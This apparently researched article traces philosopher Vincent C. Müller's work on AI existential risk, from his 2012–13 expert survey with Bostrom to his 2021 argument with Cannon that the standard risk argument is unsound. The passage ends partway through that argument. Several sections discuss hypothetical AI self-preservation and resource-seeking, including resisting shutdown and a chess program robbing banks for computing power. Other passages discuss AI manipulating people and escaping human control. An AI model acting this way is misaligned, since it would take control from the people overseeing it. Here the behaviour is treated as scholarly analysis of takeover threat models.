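# Vincent C. Müller on existential risk from superintelligence, 2012 to 2026

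## The 2012–13 expert survey with Nick Bostrom

Vincent C. Müller is a philosopher of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg in Germany. In 2012 and 2013, he and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked four groups of researchers when machines would match people at most jobs, and how that would turn out for humanity. Writers on existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, still cite the answers. Müller and Michael Cannon later argued that the standard argument for that risk is unsound. An accurate account of Müller's position has to separate four questions: whether advanced AI is coming, whether the argument for existential risk is sound, how probable the risk is, and whether it deserves study. He doubts the argument but does not deny the risk, and he has repeatedly said that it deserves research.

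Müller studied philosophy at Marburg, Hamburg, London and Oxford, and taught at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece, from 1998 to 2019. From 2011 to 2015 he was also a research fellow at Oxford, working at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre for research on large-scale risks. He organises the conference series Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI), which met in Thessaloniki in 2011. Its website lists a 2027 meeting under the newer name PhAI. In 2022, after posts at Leeds and Eindhoven, he won an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, a German research prize worth €3.5 million that came with his permanent chair at Erlangen-Nürnberg.

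### The reasoning behind the worry

Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People would not have to build one directly. If they built a machine with general ability at roughly human level, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), its abilities would include designing AI. It could therefore make a somewhat better machine, which could make a better one again. If the rounds also sped up, the result would be an *intelligence explosion*, and superintelligence might follow human-level AI quite quickly.

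A very capable machine could still be harmless, so the argument for existential risk also needs a claim about goals. Bostrom makes two. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might have manufacturing paperclips as its only goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on, because those means help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that Bostrom's wording conflates the claim that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals with the claim that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. He illustrates the difference by pointing out that money would help him with many of his goals, but it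 doesn't follow that he would rob a bank.

Together, these claims describe a machine that is more capable than people, has goals they may not share, and acts to gain resources and preserve itself. Müller argued against this reasoning in 2021, but in 2012 he and Bostrom asked only what people who work on AI believed.

### Whom they asked

Others had tried before. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, go through the earlier polls. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported one in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine "takeover" thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that it would take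 more than 50 years. Polls at conferences in 2009 and 2011 had only 21 and 35 respondents. Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger sample, drawn from camps that disagreed with each other. They sent an online questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- PT-AI: the 88 participants in Müller's 2011 Thessaloniki conference, mostly theorists, and often critical of large claims about AI.
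- AGI: 111 people who attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work and wanted the field to return to general AI.
- EETN: the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: a hundred living authors from the top of Microsoft Academic Search's citation ranking for AI.

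Of 549 people invited, 170 answered, or 31%. The rate was 65% in the AGI group, 49% in PT-AI, 29% in TOP100 and 10% in EETN. Müller and Bostrom think familiarity explains much of this, since people in the two conference groups knew who was writing to them. It has a consequence for every pooled figure in the survey. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and PT-AI another 43, so about two thirds of the "experts" came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. (A few people belonged to more than one group. They answered once, and their answers counted in each.)

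### What they asked

For their questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom coined the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided "human-level intelligence" because it was vague and tended to annoy people, and "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because those terms belonged to particular factions and might have put others off. The definition of HLMI concerns only behaviour, so respondents could use it without a theory of what intelligence is or a view about whether machines can be conscious.

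The survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence was still loose. Müller and Bostrom conceded afterwards that they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Several respondents criticised the wording in their closing remarks, which are collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Rolf Pfeifer observed that new professions appear all the time, so the list would have changed completely before any machine mastered it. An anonymous respondent thought machines built for one profession each might already have met the target, depending on how finely one divides up human work. J. Mark Bishop said that someone could expect machines to master several well-specified jobs separately and still deny that any single machine would manage most of them.

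The first of the four main questions was which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, included partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve before they estimated its date. Cognitive science came top with 47.9%, followed by artificial neural networks with 39.6%, faster hardware with 37.3% and large datasets with 35.5%. That ranking turned out to be a poor guide, since the systems behind the following decade's progress combined the last three. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain into software, while nobody in TOP100 did. Respondents' views of the approaches had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

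### When respondents expected it

For the second question, respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. For the third, they supposed that HLMI exists and gave the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The table shows the median answers among those who gave a figure.

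| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Far beyond humans within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The groups' 50% dates were surprisingly close, considering that one group had invited Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, to give a keynote. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 153 years across all respondents and a mean of 2081, four decades later than the median. The form allowed any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean a lot, and no early answer could offset them. Seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% level and 28 (16.5% of the total) did so for the 90% level.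 Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, so the 2075 figure for the 90% level covers only people who expected that level to be reached, and it would be later if the "never" answers were counted.

Before presenting any results, Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to land around 25 years ahead no matter when they are made, and in 2012 the year 2040 was 28 years ahead.

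The groups did divide on the step beyond HLMI. The AGI group, whose median was 90%, did much to raise the pooled figure for the thirty-year question to 75%, while the other three groups' medians were between 50% and 60%. Few respondents in any group expected the step within two years of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom report the thirty-year result as a forecast of superintelligence, but the question was about beating every human in *most professions*, which is a lower bar than Bostrom's "virtually all domains".

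### The 31% figure

The survey's best-known figure comes from its last question. Respondents again assumed that HLMI would exist at some point, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Overall, they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom report the sum as 31%, or "about one in three".

| Group (average probabilities) | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad | Both bad outcomes together |
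|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 31% |

More than a third of the 31% belongs to outcomes that are merely bad on balance, so it is not a probability of extinction. It is also conditional on HLMI existing, which even respondents who thought HLMI impossible had to assume. These figures are means, whereas the rest of the survey reports medians. A few answers of 80% or 90% could pull a mean well above the typical answer, and the published table doesn't show whether that happened.

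As the last column shows, both conference groups put the chance of a bad outcome at a little over a third, while both groups of mainstream AI researchers put it at about a fifth. The contrast is sharper for existential catastrophe alone, which the AGI group put at 24% and TOP100 at 8%. Weighting each group equally would lower the combined figure for a bad outcome from 31% to about 28%. Müller and Bostrom describe the difference as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. But "theoretical" fits the AGI group awkwardly, since they also report that the vast majority of its members did technical work. An interest in general AI seems at least as likely an explanation. The AGI group, who had come to Oxford to discuss it, gave the highest figure for catastrophe and were also more hopeful about an extremely good outcome than the PT-AI or TOP100 respondents.

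Even 8% is a high probability for an outcome of that kind. Prominent researchers disagreed about the risk in their comments. Stuart Russell wrote that controlling the technology would be harder than controlling engineered organisms, and told his own field that it was "time to grow up". Tom Dietterich doubted that there would be a market for machines with broad freedom to act. The main danger he saw was that HLMI might manipulate people into acting for it, but he thought this unlikely because systems with different owners would have to collude. Stephen Muggleton attributed the fear to the sale of books and films.

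### Who did not answer

Experts who think a survey's subject is nonsense tend not to take part. Dreyfus, who had argued for decades that AI research rests on a mistaken picture of the mind, declined: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought even drawing up the questions was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom printed his refusal, with permission, as typical of the problem.

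Müller and Bostrom then tried to measure the bias from non-response. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to take part. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but added that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. That caution is right, especially since the other 25 ignored the personal appeal too, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's contempt for the survey was probably among them.

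Two respondents made related complaints. Bishop suspected an over-optimistic bias unless the sample included engineers who build AI. The TOP100 results slightly support his suspicion on dates (2050 against 2040) and support it rather more on the thirty-year question. Tom Ziemke objected that people who doubted HLMI would ever exist had to assume it would to answer the last two questions, and he wondered how anyone would interpret their answers.

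Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", and they disclaimed any attempt at well-founded predictions. The dates and percentages are the respondents' forecasts, not Müller's own. In the closing paragraph, he and Bostrom give their own view and recommend research. They offer one argument for it that relies on the poll and another that does not. The second is that they know of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI will stop, or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

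### How the forecasts look in late 2026

It is too early to score the survey's forecasts properly. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, so its failure to arrive by then is very little evidence against the forecast. The median 50% date is still fourteen years away. The old answers can still be compared with newer ones.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the closest thing to a successor, a survey with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. It keeps the term HLMI but defines it much more strictly, as machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, compared with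 2060 for the same question a year earlier. For the step beyond HLMI, the median probabilities were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty, not far from Müller and Bostrom's 10% and 75%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Grace and colleagues also tested how much the form of a question affects the answer. Respondents who named a year for a fixed probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom used only the first form, which may partly explain why their date of 2040 was so early. But they also asked about professions, which may have made the date later. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all *occupations* instead of all tasks, the 50% date moved out to 2116, although the two dates should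 be nearly the same.

The newest comparable survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a standing panel that answered in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree by then, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039. This definition is stricter than HLMI in requiring top professional performance in every occupation it covers, but looser in leaving out physical work, so the shift from 2040 to 2050 doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. The 2050 median also assumes that the panel will agree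 before 2100, so for someone who holds both median views, the unconditional chance reaches 50% somewhat after 2050.

AI performance has been improving faster than panels like this expect. The same experts forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Companies pay for skilled work like this, but it is only one kind of work, and HLMI requires most professions. Todd (2026) found the same pattern across 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI experts did better than the public and superforecasters, people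 with an outstanding record of predicting world events, but still underestimated progress. These were short-range forecasts, and underestimating next year's progress doesn't prove that someone is wrong about 2050. Still, the 2040 date given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents no longer looks bold, as it did beside the 2060 date that researchers gave in 2022.

Later authors have mostly used the survey as evidence that experts are concerned, and some of its detail has been lost. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) takes the dates from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for which the poll was partly designed, and gives 2040–2050 as the median expert's date for "human-level AI", a phrase Müller and Bostrom had deliberately avoided. Thorstad begins a paper rejecting a leading argument for existential risk by listing the survey among those in which many AI researchers express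 sympathy for claims about such risk. Citing the survey is consistent with rejecting the argument, because the questionnaire asked people for probabilities and did not ask for the reasons behind them.

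## What Müller accepted and doubted, 2014 to 2020

### The Oxford conference and its special issue

The survey's AGI group came from two linked meetings in Oxford in December 2012. The first was the fifth annual conference on artificial general intelligence. The second, on 10 and 11 December, was about how the technology would affect the world, and Müller and Bostrom led its academic side. Most of the roughly 150 people at the first meeting stayed for the second.

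The Oxford Martin School's announcement of the event, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), lists questions for discussion, including how to predict the impact of superintelligent machines, which lines of research people should avoid, and how to ensure scientific rigour in a "non-experimental academic field". In their call for papers, reposted on the forum LessWrong as *AGI Impacts conference in Oxford in December*, the organisers asked for as much rigour as the subject allows. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, offered $1,000 for the best paper on AGI safety.

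The organisers accepted eleven of 39 submissions. Nine papers, including one by a keynote speaker, appeared in *Risks of artificial general intelligence* (2014), a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* that Müller edited. In it, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine built only to win at chess could become dangerous, because it might rob banks or break into computers to get money and computing power that would help it win. András Kornai argued almost the opposite, that a sufficiently rational and autonomous machine would necessarily come to understand what is moral.

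### What he accepted in 2014

In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his introduction to the issue, Müller (2014) sees no reason to think that the human level of intelligence is special, and finds it easy to imagine agents vastly superior to people. He writes that there also "seem to be reasons" to think that AI progress is accelerating and that intelligent machines would speed it up further. If high-level AI arrives, he argues, people may lose control over their fate, which he calls "a significant risk, perhaps an existential risk for humanity".

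Müller doesn't estimate how likely an existential catastrophe from superintelligence is. He thinks the risk is worth discussing whether or not AGI researchers are on the right path, though it becomes more urgent if they have a real chance of succeeding within decades. With human extinction at stake, he writes, even a small possibility, "say, 3%", is enough to motivate research, since anyone would get off a plane that had a 3% chance of crashing.

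The comparison with the aeroplane is a little loose, because getting off removes the danger to the passenger, while research reduces a danger only if it succeeds. But the argument holds even if research reduces the risk only slightly. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, so research that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 240,000 lives in expectation. The argument does require some chance that the research will achieve something, and Müller's doubts later in the same editorial are directly relevant to that.

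He also cites his survey with Bostrom but overstates it. He describes high-level machine intelligence as AI "that surpasses human ability in nearly all respects", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and well beyond what the questionnaire asked about.

### Doubts about goals

Müller raises his doubts in two closing notes, one on terminology and one on method. In the note on method, he first says that it is hard to identify, let alone control, the risks of a technology whose form nobody knows. It is also unknown when AI might pass the human level, "if at all", and whether the change would be slow enough to prepare for. The usual proposals for safety are to make the machine friendly, to keep it boxed in, or to trust that anything so intelligent would already be good. Müller objects that they all assume superintelligence would be an agent with goals, "rather like us".

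It might instead have no goals and no individuality, perhaps because it lacks conscious experience, desires or a body. He supports this by citing Dreyfus, John Searle, who is another philosophical critic of AI, and more recent work in cognitive science. He thinks their arguments indicate directions that AI is unlikely to take, and that "full agency is among them", but he doesn't spell out the arguments. This is one of the few places in the editorial where he says what he expects of future AI.

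He then asks whether an agent could have goals without being able to feel pain and pleasure. Having a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome so that a machine can pick the highest-scoring one, would not count as having goals in this sense. If real goals require feeling, a superintelligence with goals would be a moral patient, a being whose treatment matters for its own sake, and people would have obligations towards it.

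Whether machines without feelings can have real goals matters more for ethics than for safety. Omohundro's chess machine would be dangerous even without feelings if it reliably chose the highest-scoring actions and those included robbing a bank. Someone worried about existential risk could therefore concede that such machines have no real goals and restate the worry in terms of utility functions. The doubt about agency is more serious, because a system that pursues nothing over time would not collect resources or resist a shutdown. Müller accepts that superintelligence could be a risk without being an agent, but asks what anyone would then know about it.

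### Doubts about intelligence and rigour

Müller adds that calling a future system "intelligent" tells us little, because intelligence is "surely not a simple property with a one-dimensional metric". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, had warned against claims about all possible minds, and Müller extends this warning to the even larger set of possible intelligent systems. In his view, the AI of 2014 was not specific enough to narrow that set.

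Müller therefore thought there was "a serious question whether rigorous work is even possible at this point". In his view, a superintelligence might be so far beyond people that they could neither understand nor control it, however much they learned about it, though he said this step needed clarification. He warned that work on the subject risked looking more like "theological speculation" than science or analytic philosophy. He applied this warning to "our efforts", including his own, but didn't conclude that the work should stop. He wrote that he and his contributors remained convinced that "cautious progress is better than nothing".

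Müller is much harsher in his note on terminology, where he calls the word "singularity" "pretty much discredited in academic circles", with the philosopher David Chalmers as the notable exception. He associates it with transhumanism, fervour, and the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in Müller's view equates intelligence with computing power. He says the word is on its way to becoming "the trademark of a particular ideology, without academic credentials". As evidence, he points out that none of his contributors use it and that the Singularity Institute, which sponsored the conference prize, has since become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But his complaint is mostly about the label, since earlier in the editorial he quotes a classic source of the idea, the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 remark about an "ultraintelligent machine".

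Müller is a sceptic on some questions in this text but not on others. He leaves open whether superintelligence is coming. He presents the argument for risk in his own voice, then questions several assumptions its proponents make. He gives no probability and firmly supports research. He is sceptical about how much anyone knows about superintelligence, so he doubts claims that it would be safe as much as claims that it would be dangerous.

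Müller's doubts in 2014 don't extend to the orthogonality thesis, a premise he knew well from editing the 2012 journal issue in which Bostrom set it out.

### The 2016 book

The special issue had about 20,000 paper downloads in its first year, and the publisher suggested turning it into a book, for which Müller reused much of his editorial. By then the audience had changed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell had published warnings, and the current and past presidents of the main academic AI association had replied that doomsday scenarios were closer to science fiction, but had also urged colleagues to study the risks.

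In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) keeps the aeroplane example, the doubts about agency and rigour, and the criticism of "singularity". He mainly adds a description of two camps. The "existential risks" camp studies the large dangers to humanity, while the "normal ethics" camp stresses the obstacles facing AI. The book's example of the second camp is a new chapter by J. Mark Bishop, one of the survey's respondents. Bishop argues that machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight, so people should worry about known dangers such as military AI.

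Müller sides with neither Bostrom nor the sceptics about AI. He complains that Bostrom dismisses consciousness and mental content in a footnote and ignores cognitive science. He agrees with Dreyfus, who compared overconfident AI researchers to someone who thinks that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. But he also agrees with Bostrom that past overoptimistic predictions don't show that AI is impossible. "Both sides could be wrong," he writes, and if superintelligence is possible, people should examine its consequences while taking into account Bishop's arguments about its limits.

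Some smaller changes make the danger more prominent. Müller now thinks that superintelligence would probably be either extremely bad or extremely good for humanity. The survey's respondents had given those two extremes a combined probability of only 42%, though they were judging the effects of HLMI. He drops the remark about moral patients. In the last sentence, he replaces "nothing" with "rushing headlong into the dark" as the alternative to cautious progress. He also now demands that anyone who claims that superintelligence is coming and would be an existential risk say what they mean by "intelligent".

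### Thirty steps to the Moon

In October 2017 Müller gave a talk in Cologne about how far faster computers could take AI. The printed transcript, *In 30 Schritten zum Mond?* ("To the Moon in 30 steps?", Müller 2018), sets the singularity aside and deals only with the route to human-level AI. The title comes from a puzzle about how far 30 steps take you if each is twice as long as the last. Müller told the audience that they reach the Moon and that he had checked the sum. With a first step of one metre, the total is 2³⁰ − 1 metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres, which is nearly three times as far, so he had underestimated exponential growth himself.

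Müller said that Kurzweil's critics were rejecting too much. In his view, Kurzweil was wrong to equate speed with intelligence, but the growth in computing power was real and had enormous effects. The AI researcher Toby Walsh had remarked that a fast-thinking dog is still a dog. Müller wasn't so sure, and said he would feel uneasy about controlling a dog that thought much faster than he did.

But for faster computers and more data to lead all the way to human-level AI, he argued, five assumptions would have to hold:

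- Intelligence has one dimension, and people can measure it.
- AI researchers don't need cognitive science.
- Computation is sufficient for cognition.
- Present techniques will scale up.
- Engineers can turn laboratory results into working technology.

The printed summary calls all five dubious, but Müller's judgments in the talk varied more. He thought the third was clearly false, because a cognitive system probably has to interact with the physical world. He said "perhaps yes" on whether present techniques would be enough, but added that nobody really knew.

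### The Stanford Encyclopedia entry

Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* appeared in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on 30 April 2020. Most of it deals with existing problems such as privacy, bias and autonomous weapons. The last of its main debates is titled "Singularity", a word he had earlier called discredited. In the article, he uses it to mean the point at which AI systems take over the development of AI and humans lose control of that development.

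He sets out the case for a singularity quite sympathetically. Kurzweil had extrapolated from a doubling of computing power about every two years and arrived at a singularity in 2045. Müller repeats his objection to equating processing power with intelligence, but adds that actual growth had been faster than Kurzweil's trend. Rising investment had multiplied the computing power used to train the largest systems by 300,000 between 2012 and 2018, where Kurzweil's rate would have given a factor of seven. The Moon puzzle returns too, with the right answer. (The mistake was still there in Müller's final draft, dated 31 March.)

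Müller notes that the argument from superintelligence to risk depends on superintelligence not bringing benevolence with it. Kantian philosophers have held that greater rationality leads to a better grasp of morality and a better ability to act on it. Müller contrasts this view with the orthogonality thesis, which he states as the claim that rationality and morality are "entirely independent dimensions", and he doesn't say which is right. His version of the thesis is stronger than Bostrom's, which is only about which combinations are possible and allows some to be much more common than others.

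Müller's first objection develops his doubt that intelligence is one-dimensional. He writes that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligent agents form a *totally ordered* set. This requires that one of any two agents ranks above the other, and that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. The first condition fails if intelligence consists of several abilities, because one agent may be better at chess and another at moving through a crowd, with no fact about which is more intelligent overall. In Cologne he had used football to show how the second can fail, since team A can beat team B, and B can beat C, yet A can still lose to C.

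This is a good objection to drawing intelligence as a line that AI climbs, with mice low on the line and humans higher up. It is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, because a system could meet Bostrom's definition even if there is no way to rank the domains against each other. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires even less at the start, only a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

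Müller writes that, despite some efforts, the assumptions behind the "powerful narrative" of superintelligence and singularity "have not been investigated in detail". A singularity might be conceptually or practically impossible, or might simply not happen, for instance because people prevent it. The philosophically interesting question, he thinks, is whether it is a "myth" unrelated to the path of actual AI research. Many people who build AI assume it is, and he suggests this may be because they fear bad publicity, because they overestimate the practical problems, or because they have good reasons to think current research unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Only the last explanation would count against a singularity, and he cites his own forthcoming work in support of it. He also asks whether the concern is just a story about fictional AI, based on human fears.

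Müller still concludes that the topic deserves discussion. He argues that even someone who finds the objections compelling faces "a significant possibility that one may turn out to be wrong", and that the impact would be very high. The aeroplane argument began with a given probability of disaster, whereas here the probability comes from the chance of a mistake in one's own reasoning. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the objections, and thinks a singularity is impossible if they hold but 10% likely if they fail. That person should give it an overall probability of 1%. Müller thinks discussion is justified even when the probability is "very low", but he doesn't say how low would be too low.

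Müller mostly reports other writers' views on existential risk. They argue that a superintelligence might have preferences that conflict with human existence, or might end it through indifference, and that it matters little whether this happens in 30 years or 3,000. He observes that they rarely connect the subject with the general ethics of risk. He now mentions the doubt about agency, prominent in 2014, only in a passing reference to work on AI that is not an agent.

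Müller still compares discussions of superintelligence to theology, but more mildly. He writes that talk of omniscient beings, a last day and immortality gives these discussions "clear religious undertones", a claim the published text qualifies with "sometimes" and the draft did not. He continues the joke by casting the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as the atheist. Domingos says the real problem is that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

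Müller's handbook chapter *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes a shorter version of the section. This version keeps both the complaint about uninvestigated assumptions and the case for discussing an improbable singularity. Müller posted the chapter as a preprint in 2025, but the manuscript is dated 15 April 2020, two weeks before the encyclopedia entry came out, so it is not evidence of his views after ChatGPT's release.

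## The 2021 argument that the case for existential risk is unsound

Müller complained in his 2020 encyclopedia entry that the assumptions behind superintelligence still lacked a detailed investigation. He attempted one the next year with Michael Cannon, whom he was supervising at Eindhoven. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct what they call the standard argument for existential risk and conclude that it is unsound. Scholarly papers opposing the case for existential risk are rare, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) name this one as an exception in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

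### One word, two meanings

An argument is *valid* if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises really are true. The reconstruction has two premises:

- The *singularity claim*: there is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, and humans would be unable to control it.
- The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

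The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true "under the right interpretation", but they object that "intelligence" has to mean something different in each for both to be true. Accepting the premises commits Müller to more than before, since in 2014 and 2020 he had left open whether superintelligence was coming.

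In the singularity claim, they argue, "intelligence" means *general intelligence*, which is human-like and includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They base this on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which uses human performance as the standard of comparison. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find effective means to a given goal without reflecting on that goal. The model for this is decision theory, in which a rational agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. The calculation starts from given utilities and doesn't include assessing whether they are worth having.

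They mark the two meanings of "intelligence" with the subscripts g and i. The premises are that AI with *general* superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of control, and that any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals. Nothing follows from these premises about the goals of the generally intelligent system. It's the same mistake as reasoning that because Ann keeps her money in a bank, and a bank is the edge of a river, Ann keeps her money at the edge of a river.

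One might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, and their reasoning is valid. For example, skill at arithmetic is compatible with any opinion about lotteries, but a good grasp of probability may not be, even though it includes arithmetic.

Cannon posted the paper on LessWrong and asked for objections, and Müller answered many of them under the name VCM. One commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI mostly think a superintelligence could escape control, not that it definitely would. Müller agreed that the weaker claim might be enough. He also gave a more formal version of the argument: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then humanity faces an existential risk, and there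 is such a prospect. This version is valid, so the dispute is over whether a single system can meet both conditions. The paper examines two ways it might.

### Would a general intelligence keep its goals?

Both premises can be read as claims about general intelligence, but Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis is then no longer plausible. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether that was a good way to spend a life, and stop. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. A defender of the thesis would have to say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but wouldn't, would never revise them as a result, or would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon think any of these answers would need substantial new arguments, because people do sometimes reflect, revise and act.

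The mathematician Olle Häggström replied two months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and would act on whatever goal it had. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but doubts that it would change its goal, because an agent needs some standard for comparing two goals, and until it switches, its only standard is its present goal. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would decide whether to switch to preserving ecosystems by comparing how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep its present goal.

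The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if a machine switched for that reason, its final goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not just to make paperclips.

He allows exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine will give up its original goal for the sake of paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, contains similar cases. These cases refute only a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any goal is compatible with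 nearly any level of intelligence in *every* environment. They don't refute a weak form, which holds that each such pair is possible in *some* environment.

Several LessWrong commenters thought that people revise only their intermediate goals. A child raised to make paperclips may have wanted a parent's approval all along, and will stop making them once approval no longer depends on it. Müller conceded that he and Cannon had "no theory of goals". This is a serious gap, because their main evidence here is that humans can revise their goals.

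Even if people do revise their final goals, this does little to support Müller and Cannon's argument. Another commenter observed that people are generally intelligent, and yet one devotes his life to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, another to reaching nirvana, and another to exterminating whole peoples. The argument for existential risk requires only a superintelligence with a dangerous goal that survives reflection, not one that could have *any* goal. To block it, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection reliably removes dangerous goals, whereas they argue that general intelligence makes reflection possible. On the forum, Müller suggested assuming that the results of reflection are "not random". A commenter replied that they could be non-random and still be terrible for humans.

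### How a chess program leaves the board

The other way is to read both premises as claims about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, but ask how it would become dangerous. AlphaZero already plays chess and Go far better than any human, and it is not a threat to anyone. A chess program optimises its play and has no information about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like. They use the word *frame* for the set of considerations that a system treats as relevant to its task. The term comes from the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify what is relevant in a given situation.

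Omohundro's chess machine, which might rob a bank to get computing power, has to consider things outside the game of chess. People do this easily. An adult playing a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and lose on purpose. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a dangerous AI would need the general's ability. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that such an AI could realise what is relevant but not that it should reflect on its goals.

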